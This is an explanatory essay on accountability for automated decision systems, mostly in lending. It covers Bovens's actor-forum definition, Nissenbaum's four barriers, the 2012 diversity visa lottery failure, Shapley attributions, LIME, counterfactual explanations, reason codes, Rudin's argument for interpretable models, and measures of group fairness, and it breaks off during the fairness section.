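# Accountable AI: explanations, bias reduction and robustness in deployed decision systems

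## What it means to hold a decision system to account

Accountable AI means making organisations answer for decisions they make with the help of computer models. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, and governments to rule on benefits, student loans and tax returns. Explanation methods describe how a model arrived at an output, bias work measures gaps between groups and tries to narrow them, and robustness work checks whether a result that held in testing still holds when conditions change. These techniques support accountability, but making anyone answerable also takes an institution, such as a court or a regulator, with the power to ask questions and act on the answers.

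Scoring people by formula is older than machine learning. In 1978, the District Attorney's office in Harris County, Texas, developed a scale to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, 2022). Its seven questions covered matters such as previous offences, family in the area and a telephone at home. A lawyer could read the whole scale and dispute it. Current models may combine hundreds of features in formulas that are hard to explain. Automation has also shifted discretion from tax inspectors and welfare workers to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, 2012). Those experts rarely see how their choices affect people.

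### From application form to letter

A decision system is the whole chain that produces a decision about a person: the data, model, cut-off, fixed rules, any human reviewer and the final notice. For example, a hypothetical lender uses a model to predict default, meaning failure to repay. The model's inputs are the applicant's missed payments, length of credit history and postcode. The vendor, the firm that sells the model, trained it on the lender's past loans by adjusting it until its estimates fitted the known outcomes as closely as possible. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people.

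The lender approves an applicant when the estimated probability of default, *p*, is below a cut-off, *t*. The model does not set *t*. If the lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on a default, the expected profit in dollars is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.10. A lender that had other costs, or that wanted to grow quickly, would choose another cut-off and refuse different people using the same model.

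Suppose a model gives an applicant with two missed payments and a three-year credit history an estimate of 0.14. A fixed rule has already removed anyone whose identity the lender could not confirm. A loan officer reviews estimates between 0.09 and 0.11 and may overrule the model, but 0.14 is outside that range, so no one reviews this application. Software then selects a reason code, a short standard statement such as "credit history too short", and prints it in the refusal letter.

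Harm can enter at any of these points. The past loans may carry the prejudice of earlier loan officers into the model, which *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes as a common origin of computer bias. The article also notes that a computer cannot weigh a kind of information it cannot receive. If the applicant missed both payments during a hospital stay, a human adviser could take that into account, but the lender's model has no input for it.

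What counts as a fault also depends on how much of a system's use and effects one examines. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of credit scoring. One can ask whether the score reflects the borrower's risk, whether it works when loan officers and applicants use it, or whether it distorts credit markets and burdens groups that are already worse off. An engineer may show that the system follows its specification exactly, but political and legal demands for accountability often concern whether the specification contains the right rules.

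### Actor, forum, consequences

The most influential definition of accountability comes from political science. Mark Bovens developed it to study the institutions of the European Union, when the concept resembled, in his words, "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

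The actor must be a person or an organisation, so in the example it is the lender, not the model. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a regulator, a journalist or the refused applicant, so a press release to the general public does not qualify. The actor must have an obligation, which can be informal, to both explain and justify its conduct. Reporting that the estimate was 0.14 and the cut-off 0.10 explains the refusal, while defending the use of postcodes in lending would begin to justify it. The forum must be able to question the account and judge the conduct.

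Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences or only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes consequences because without them an actor merely provides information. They need only be possible, and they can include fines or a ruined reputation. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still obtain redress.

Accountability is easy to confuse with several related ideas. Transparency means openness about a system and how it was made. Bovens treats it as a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information, but a lender could publish its entire code without anybody having the standing to question it. Moral responsibility concerns what a person did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions on which most analyses agree: a causal link to the outcome, the ability to foresee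 it, and the freedom to act otherwise. The analyst who proposed postcode as an input might meet all three and never have to answer to anyone, while the chief executive has to answer for a choice she didn't make. Liability concerns who compensates the victim, and a firm can pay a settlement without explaining anything. Trustworthiness is a quality that makes it reasonable to rely on someone. A scrupulous lender may be trustworthy even if no forum can question it, and regular questioning by a regulator may not make a careless lender trustworthy.

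The definition does not specify who *ought* to answer to whom. A lender that answered only to its shareholders would satisfy it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use moral philosophy to fill this gap. They argue that anyone who contributes to harm through faulty action is a candidate for the role of actor, and that those who suffer the harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. On this view, the refused applicant has a claim to be heard even if no statute grants one.

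Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, but giving an account of a decision depends on records made earlier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* therefore pairs answerability with auditability. Its example is a rejected job applicant who asks whether a CV filter discriminated. The employer can answer properly only if the project team logged its design choices and bias tests as it worked.

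### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computerisation was eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She also co-wrote the 2022 paper, which applies each barrier to machine learning.

"Many hands" refers to the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to an outcome. At the lender, a credit bureau supplied the payment records, the vendor's engineers chose the type of model, an analyst set the cut-off and someone in compliance wrote the reason codes. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers build on software toolkits and pre-trained models made by many others elsewhere. Bias may begin in the choice of data and grow during model selection. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless consider tracing such harms a technical problem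 that people can address. Forums have also long been able to avoid this difficulty by holding the organisation to account as a single body. Bovens notes that courts often do this, so they need not work out which official did what.

Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean errors in modelling and design as well as coding, and she complained that people accept them as a fact of nature. Statistical models make it more plausible to excuse errors as inevitable, since every useful model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Its developers could dismiss each missed tumour as one of the errors they predicted, and if accuracy later fell, they could excuse that as a bug.

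In *Opening the sources of accountability*, Shay David (2004) distinguishes programming faults from failures that arise when the world departs from the designers' model of it. One of his examples is an American missile warning system that mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. He would not hold the engineers to account for such a failure in the way he would for bad code. The distinction is reasonable for a surprise like that, but it does little to excuse the lender, because borrowers' circumstances change with every recession and a lender can watch for the change. As tools improve, it also becomes negligent to miss errors that nobody could once have caught.

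Blaming the computer ends the inquiry at something that cannot be held responsible. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A firm can make a subtler version of this excuse with a mathematical guarantee, by pointing out that its error rate stayed within the promised bound, even though people chose that bound. Cooper and colleagues observe that a developer can call a wrong decision a bug when pressed about the individual and normal performance when pressed about the system. They also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", because it assigns accountability to the algorithm instead of its owner. Their evidence that barriers to accountability can weaken comes from research on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists mostly traced discriminatory outputs to biased or unbalanced training data, and came to expect modellers to correct for it, rather than dismissing the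 outputs as bugs or as an inherent feature of machine learning.

Ownership without liability describes an industry that claims strong property rights in its products but denies responsibility for the damage they do. Vendors have cited trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and their licence terms deny liability. A lender that buys a model on such terms may have to explain it without having the right to inspect it.

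Nissenbaum proposed an explicit standard of care for software and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody proves fault. David accepts the standard of care but rejects strict liability as unjust for software, preferring visible code and standards that developers impose on themselves. Cooper and colleagues defend strict liability because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. Visible code would do little to hold a lender to account, because so much depends on the training data and the cut-off. A forum can measure a firm against the standard it sets for itself, but someone else must still impose the consequences.

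### Why combine explanation, bias work and robustness

The argument for pursuing explanations, bias reduction and robustness together starts from the fact that a forum needs reasons to judge a decision. A regulator who knows only that a lender refused an applicant cannot tell whether the refusal was sound or arbitrary. Explanation methods supply some of the material the lender can use to justify it.

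Reasons given one case at a time can hide discrimination, however accurate they are. Every refusal letter might truthfully cite a short credit history while the lender refuses 60 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 30 percent from another. No single letter would reveal the gap. A forum that enforces discrimination law therefore also needs a comparison across many applicants, which is the business of bias measurement. (A gap alone does not prove unlawful treatment, but it tells the forum where to ask for a justification.)

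Explanations and group comparisons describe how the system treated the people in the test at the time of the test. If the lender then begins to advertise to recent immigrants, whose credit histories are short for reasons unrelated to reliability, last year's findings may no longer hold. The forum has to judge the lender's current decisions, so it needs some assurance that the earlier results still apply. Robustness work is meant to provide that assurance.

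If these premises hold, a lender that provides only part of this evidence leaves some of its conduct impossible to judge. Even the full set may not be enough, and its parts may conflict. For example, measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which applicants may prefer to keep private. Vendors such as IBM use a similar grouping, as do Gursoy and Kakadiaris, who based theirs on a literature review. Their audit benchmark has 56 criteria and draws on explainability, nondiscrimination and robustness, as well as transparency, privacy and security, and social context. The benchmark is good evidence of what specialists recommend, but a literature review and an expert focus group could not establish whether organisations that meet the criteria answer for more of their decisions.

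### Two hard cases

A lender could send every refused applicant an accurate explanation, publish monthly test results and pass every test, yet still be unaccountable on Bovens's definition. This would be so if no regulator covered it, its contracts ruled out lawsuits, and nobody at the firm had to reply to complaints. Applicants would have no say in what the lender measures or what counts as a pass, and an applicant who thought postcode an improper ground for refusal would have nowhere to take the objection. If the system failed the next month, the firm would not have to face any consequences. The lender might still treat people better than a regulated competitor does, because accountability is a relation and does not guarantee good decisions. It would be accountable if newspapers examined the published results and the firm felt bound to respond, since informal obligations and damage to reputation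 both count under the definition.

Each year the US State Department offers 50,000 "diversity visas" by lottery, and people who lose get no reason beyond chance. The department received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 lottery. It posted the results on May 1, 2011, then took them down after complaints that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of the submission period. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won. David Donahue, the deputy assistant secretary of state whose office oversaw the lottery, apologised and explained what had happened in an online video, as the Associated Press (2011) reported. The department voided the draw and held another.

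Some of the original winners sued. The D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) sets out the account that the department had to give. Kirit Amin, the former director of its consular technology office, stated in two sworn declarations that a new randomising program had failed to randomise. It took petitions in the order they were stored on the hard drives, so 98 percent of the winners came from the first two days. The rest came from later petitions that the database had used to fill gaps on the drives. The plaintiffs argued that this could not explain all the results. The judges rejected the objection and upheld the department's decision.

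Every part of Bovens's definition is present here, including possible consequences, since the plaintiffs had asked the court to make the department honour the first draw. Yet the department had to justify only the procedure, because no official could have told a losing entrant why someone else deserved the visa more. The reasons a forum needs therefore depend on what the decision-maker claims. Someone running a lottery claims only that entrants have equal chances. A lender owes reasons that bear on the individual, because it claims that the people it refuses are worse risks than those it approves.

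Accountability after the event did not prevent the failure, and the causes look much like Nissenbaum's barriers. Geisel (2011), the department's deputy inspector general, reported in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* that the technology office had replaced a program that had worked for years. One contractor wrote, tested and installed the new program, while the contractor that ran the old one did not know about the change and was preparing to run the old one again. The tests covered the regional limits and the total number of winners, but nobody checked whether the order was random. Managers in the technology office said they were unsure which office administered the visa programme. Geisel recommended putting a single directorate in charge.

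## What explanation tools compute, and when the result is a reason

A lender that refuses someone as a bad risk can give a global or a local explanation. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by ranking the inputs that matter most across all applicants. A local explanation describes one output, such as the estimate for one refused applicant. A regulator reviewing the model mainly needs the global kind, and the applicant needs the local kind. Income might be the most important input overall but make no difference to someone with average earnings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that an input can also matter for one output but not overall. Because an accurate description of a complex model is usually too complicated to follow, the paper suggests showing users a small, varied set of individually explained cases.

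### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An attribution is a number for how much one input moved a model's output, relative to a chosen baseline. Suppose the lender's model estimates an average default risk of 8 percent across all applicants, and 20 percent for a woman with missed payments and a short credit history. Someone who knew only about the missed payments would expect her estimate to be 14 percent. Someone who knew only about the short history would expect 10 percent. How much of the 12-point difference between 8 and 20 belongs to each fact depends on which one comes first:

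| Order | Missed payments add | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 14 − 8 = 6 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Short history first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

Alone, the two facts would add 6 and 2 points. Together they add 12, and averaging over the two orders splits the extra 4 points equally. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For *n* inputs, the attribution of input *i* is

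φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected output given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of input orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is ½ for each *S*, so missed payments get ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned Shapley's rule into a tool called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley's rule meets three conditions. First, the attributions plus the baseline must equal the output. Second, an absent input must get zero. Third, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

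The theorem holds once *v* is fixed, but it doesn't define what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models cannot accept a blank field, so the software must substitute a value. The calculation also grows quickly, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer shortcuts, one of which treats the inputs as independent, although they rarely are in credit data.

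### Fitting a line near one case

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works as follows:

1. Break the case into simple pieces, such as the words in a document.
2. Create thousands of variants by removing pieces at random.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its output.
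4. Give more weight to variants that resemble the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with a limited number of terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

For a loan, the variants would be invented applicants with somewhat different records. A coefficient might show the estimate rising by 3 points for each missed payment.

In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier would have failed on posts from elsewhere, and its accuracy score did not reveal this.

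LIME is less suited to explaining refusals. If the model's output curves sharply near the applicant, a straight line fits it poorly. Even a good fit describes only the slope near the applicant, and the nearest record that would be approved may be far away. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) reject LIME for credit on this ground in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. LIME's coefficients also need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that they do if a particular formula replaces LIME's weights, because the regression then returns Shapley values.

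### "Approved if ..."

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have been approved with $5,000 more income". A lender can provide one without publishing its model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend looking for the smallest such change, or offering several. They say that the explanation describes how the score depends on its inputs and requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world.

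An applicant who wants to act on the advice does need that knowledge. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify four assumptions behind the advice, including that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises her income but resets her length of employment to zero, so the lender may refuse her again. If she stays in her job and waits for a raise, both increase, so she needs less extra income than the letter said.

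Finding the "smallest change" also requires a common scale for dollars and years. Software usually takes the scale from the spread of values in the training data. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two would give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that this difficulty is hard to measure and may change as she tries.

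The advice also assumes that credit is the applicant's only concern. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance will not stay in her job to improve her chances of getting a loan. It also assumes that the model is stable and has two possible outcomes, and that moving in the recommended direction always helps. But lenders retrain their models, and they set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose to explain how to get whichever rate earns the lender the most. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model changes. This would address retraining but not the other problems.

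A counterfactual can also omit the main reason for a refusal. If an applicant's low score came mostly from her age and a little from her debts, the easiest way to get approved might be to pay off a debt, and a letter based on that counterfactual would not mention age.

### From numbers to four reasons

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and in practice they give no more than four. To turn attributions into reason codes, a lender has to choose a baseline, group the inputs, rank the groups and word the result. The procedure of Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo is a useful example because the bank later applied for a patent on it.

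The woman's attributions above use the average applicant as their baseline. A refusal letter has to explain why the lender did not approve her, so an approved applicant is a more natural baseline. Nair and colleagues list several candidates: a record with near-perfect values (which they describe as common practice), a record with median values, or the nearest point at which the model would approve. Their method replaces the baseline record's values with the refused applicant's, one input at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order of replacement.

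The choice of comparison group can change the leading reason given for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passes that the model treated as most similar. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of her available credit. Against the random group, the late payment was the main reason and her card use counted slightly in her favour. Against the similar group, all of whom had also paid late, her card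 use was the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the switch was unusually large, and real portfolios may show more or fewer switches than their simulation.

Models often contain several measures of the same thing, and how a lender groups them can change which reason ranks first. Suppose five measures of late payment contribute 1 point each and income contributes 3. Income ranks first if the lender lists every measure separately, but adding the late-payment measures together puts late payment first with 5 points. Some grouping is hard to avoid. For example, changing only one of credit used, credit limit and the ratio between them would describe an impossible record. But a letter that names only the group doesn't tell the applicant whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

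*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) tests the Wells Fargo procedure on an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy card use together raise her risk score by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 units each to her short history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting her card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and both would be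 ranked as having no effect.

The official commentary on the US rules allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. This is harmless if longer is always better. But Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Under that model, "length of employment" would not tell an applicant whether her time in the job was too short or too long.

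A truthful letter may still leave out most of the explanation. Suppose 200 inputs put an applicant 12 points above the baseline and the largest four contribute 1 point each. A letter that lists those four accounts for a third of the difference. It omits the size of each effect, anything that counted in her favour, how close she came and what she should avoid changing. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that the commentary discourages longer lists on the ground that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. That is a fair judgement about what people will read, but a court or regulator has no reason to accept the same limit and can ask for the full set of attributions.

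### What moved the model, what causes default, what justifies refusal

"We refused you because of missed payments" can mean that missed payments raised the model's estimate of default risk, that they cause people to default, or that they are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. Attributions give direct evidence only for the first claim, and even that evidence is less reliable when inputs are correlated.

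Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, half live in a certain district, and 90 percent of the district's residents have missed a payment. The model ignores the district and estimates a risk of 20 percent for anyone who has missed a payment and 4 percent for everyone else. The estimate for a resident who has missed a payment is therefore 8 points above the average of 12 percent.

The interventional version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones. It gives missed payments all 8 points and the district none. The conditional version fills in unknown inputs using their relationship to the known ones. Learning that someone lives in the district raises the expected estimate from 12 to 18.4 percent, because most residents have missed a payment. Averaging over both orders gives the district 3.2 points and missed payments 4.8. Both versions use Shapley's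 formula and their points add up to 8, but they define *v* differently.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats a similar two-input example as evidence that the conditional version misleads. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur together, which can produce implausibly large attributions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues hold that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's inputs by each version, and replaced up to ten inputs, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

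That result was almost guaranteed, because in the simple model Chen and colleagues used, an interventional attribution measures how much the score moves when an input returns to its average. Still, the interventional version suits a refusal letter, which is supposed to name factors that the lender scored, because it cannot credit an input that the model ignores. The conditional version can help detect discrimination by revealing that ethnicity, which the lender left out, is closely linked to inputs that the model uses. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary check of correlations can find this too.

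Neither version shows what causes default. A factory closure in the district could have led to both the missed payments and later defaults, so the missed payments could help predict default without causing it. Deleting them from the applicant's record would then cut her estimate from 20 to 4 percent without changing her real risk. Sudjianto and Burakov separately ask how much an input adds to a prediction of default once the rest of the record is known. If a file lists the same late payment twice, the model may put a large weight on either entry, even though neither adds information once the other is known.

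The forum must judge whether an input justifies a refusal, however accurate the attribution. A lender would find a refusal based on missed payments easier to defend than one based on the district. Accurate attributions are still necessary, because a lender that gives false reasons has not justified the refusal. They may also affect which inputs a lender chooses. *Five policy uses* quotes a lending executive on the question model builders have to ask themselves: "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?"

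### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining complicated ones after the fact. Interpretable models are simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a points score, or an additive model in which each input makes a separate contribution.

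Rudin begins with fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may not describe how it works, since two models can use different inputs to reach the same outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion did not follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such models use.

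This objection is strong against LIME and other stand-in models but weaker against Shapley attributions, which come from running the actual model and can be exact. However, Shapley attributions describe only a narrow aspect of the model. It is also unclear what fidelity requires. Shanklin and colleagues examine three published tests: whether attributions predict changes in the output, whether the named inputs are enough to support it, and whether removing them weakens it. They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

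Rudin's next premise is that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is always true to the calculation. Anyone can check the arithmetic of a points score, which is a real advantage, but explaining the score still requires a choice of baseline. In a linear model, each input contributes its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, so changing the baseline can change the leading reason. Rules avoid this problem. Rudin describes a model that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several conditions, such as having both a recent late payment and a high share of accounts paid late. Any condition the applicant meets is enough to explain the refusal. But if she meets three and the letter names only one, she can fix that one and be refused again.

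The most disputed premise is that simplicity need not cost accuracy when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and payment history. Rudin offers three cases:

- In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a complex model of default and then explain it. An additive model won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on the contest data.
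- COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about equally well in one Florida county.
- When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Understanding the results let her team correct the data, which helped more.

She also gives the theoretical reason that finite data usually allow many models that are equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently, which is called multiplicity. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple.

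Rudin presents this as a conjecture. The public version of the FICO data has only about 10,000 records, while a large bank may have millions, with many more inputs. Lundberg and Lee started from the opposite impression, that complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets. Rudin replies that journals favour papers reporting large gains, which encourages researchers to tune the simple competitors badly. Both could be right about different datasets. Her 2018 results also don't compare simple models with methods developed since, and a bank may care about a difference in accuracy that a researcher would call negligible.

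Her two proposals are more persuasive than the general claim. The stronger one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A lender would then have to show, on its own data, how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model, and a regulator could decide whether that accuracy justified using a model that is harder to understand.

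Rudin answers several objections to simple models. Building a good one takes expertise and computing time, but she thinks this is worth it to avoid mistakes in high-stakes decisions. She argues that applicants can't game a published formula if it is well designed, because their scores will improve only when their creditworthiness does. Few scores meet that standard, since people can often change an input without changing the behaviour behind it. She concedes most on trade secrets, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if its formula fitted on an index card. The only remedy she sees is public policy.

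### Six kinds of explanation

All the methods so far address why a model produced an output. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the word more broadly. As it stood in April 2024, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* listed six kinds, which would give the refused applicant the following:

| Kind | What the lender would tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why it refused her, in plain language |
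| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which information about her it used, and where that came from |
| Fairness | How it guards against bias, and whether it treated her equitably |
| Safety and performance | How it keeps the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust |
| Impact | How it considers and monitors the effects on her and on society |

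The guidance also distinguishes explaining a particular outcome from explaining the process behind it, such as how the lender chose and tested its training data. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals give part of the rationale for an outcome. They cannot identify the person who will review the decision or show that a credit bureau's records are correct.

This makes "explainable" an ambiguous selling point. A vendor may mean that its product charts attributions, while a customer who has read the ICO's list may expect evidence of fairness and reliability as well. A fairness explanation requires proof that the lender treated the applicant the same as others like her, and attributions for her case alone cannot provide that.

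## How bias is measured and reduced

A forum can compare a lender's treatment of two groups in several ways, and the results may disagree. Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for loans. If the lender approved everyone, 480 people in A and 240 in B would repay. The lender uses a model to predict who will repay, and in each group it approves 75 percent of the people who would repay and 25 percent of those who would default.

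| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 480 | 240 |
| Would default | 120 | 160 |
| Repayers approved | 360 | 180 |
| Defaulters approved | 30 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 390/600 = 65% | 220/400 = 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 360/390 = 92% | 180/220 = 82% |

### Three measures and a rule of thumb

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay, and G the applicant's group. Three common measures of fairness are:

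- Equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B), and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B). The lender wrongly refuses the same share of repayers in each group and wrongly approves the same share of defaulters.
- Equal predictive value: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). Approved applicants repay equally often in each group.

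The lender in the example has equal error rates, but its selection rates and predictive values differ.

Academic work on fairness has concentrated on error rates, while US regulators and courts have generally looked at gaps in favourable outcomes, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. The usual statistic is the adverse impact ratio (AIR), the selection rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If B is the protected group, the AIR is 55/65, or about 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, which comes from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this lender passes. (The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since called the hiring guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional.)

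The AIR does not account for sample size. With 1,000 applicants, a 10-point gap would arise by chance less than once in 500 times, so the lender's gap is almost certainly real even though the lender passes the AIR test. A firm that approves four of five people from one group and three of five from another has an AIR of 0.75, but a single decision accounts for the difference. Testers therefore check statistical significance too. They may also calculate the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

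### When a gap is discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, with or without malice. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a protected group through a neutral-looking practice without sufficient justification. In a disparate impact case against a lender, the plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The lender may reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff may then answer that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller gap.

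A difference in approval rates is therefore only the start of a case, and in lending it is often not enough even for that. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare *qualified* applicants. The lender in the example approves 75 percent of the people in each group who would repay, and it could offer this as evidence that it treats equally creditworthy people alike. Equal approval rates would not prove fair treatment either, since a lender could reach them by refusing reliable applicants from B and approving unreliable ones.

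*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used profit to look for discrimination in the prices of 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. If a lender sets interest rates that accurately reflect risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, and an unusually high return suggests that the lender overcharged that group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. By this test, the prices favoured Black borrowers and men.

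The likely cause was poor calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 10 percent of the members it rates at a 10 percent risk of default do default. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or sex. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Adding race and sex corrected the errors, but would have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, and US law forbids using them.

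The profit test covers only loans that were made, so a lender that refused minority applicants at random but priced its remaining loans correctly would pass. The test also treats any price difference that reflects risk as fair. This follows the court decisions Coots and colleagues cite, but someone who thinks a group's higher risk results from past injustice may not accept that its members should pay more for loans.

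Banks sometimes choose a measure of bias that favours them. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors involved in fair lending. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if the gap between groups is no wider in the predictions than in the past rates. This test can show that the model doesn't add to an existing disparity, but it doesn't show that the lender needs a model with a disparity that large.

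### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender wants approved applicants in B to repay as often as those in A, 92 percent of the time. If it still approves 180 repayers from B, it can approve only 15 of B's defaulters instead of 40. It would then approve 9 percent of defaulters in B and 25 percent in A, so the error rates would no longer match. B's approval rate would fall to 49 percent and the AIR to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold.

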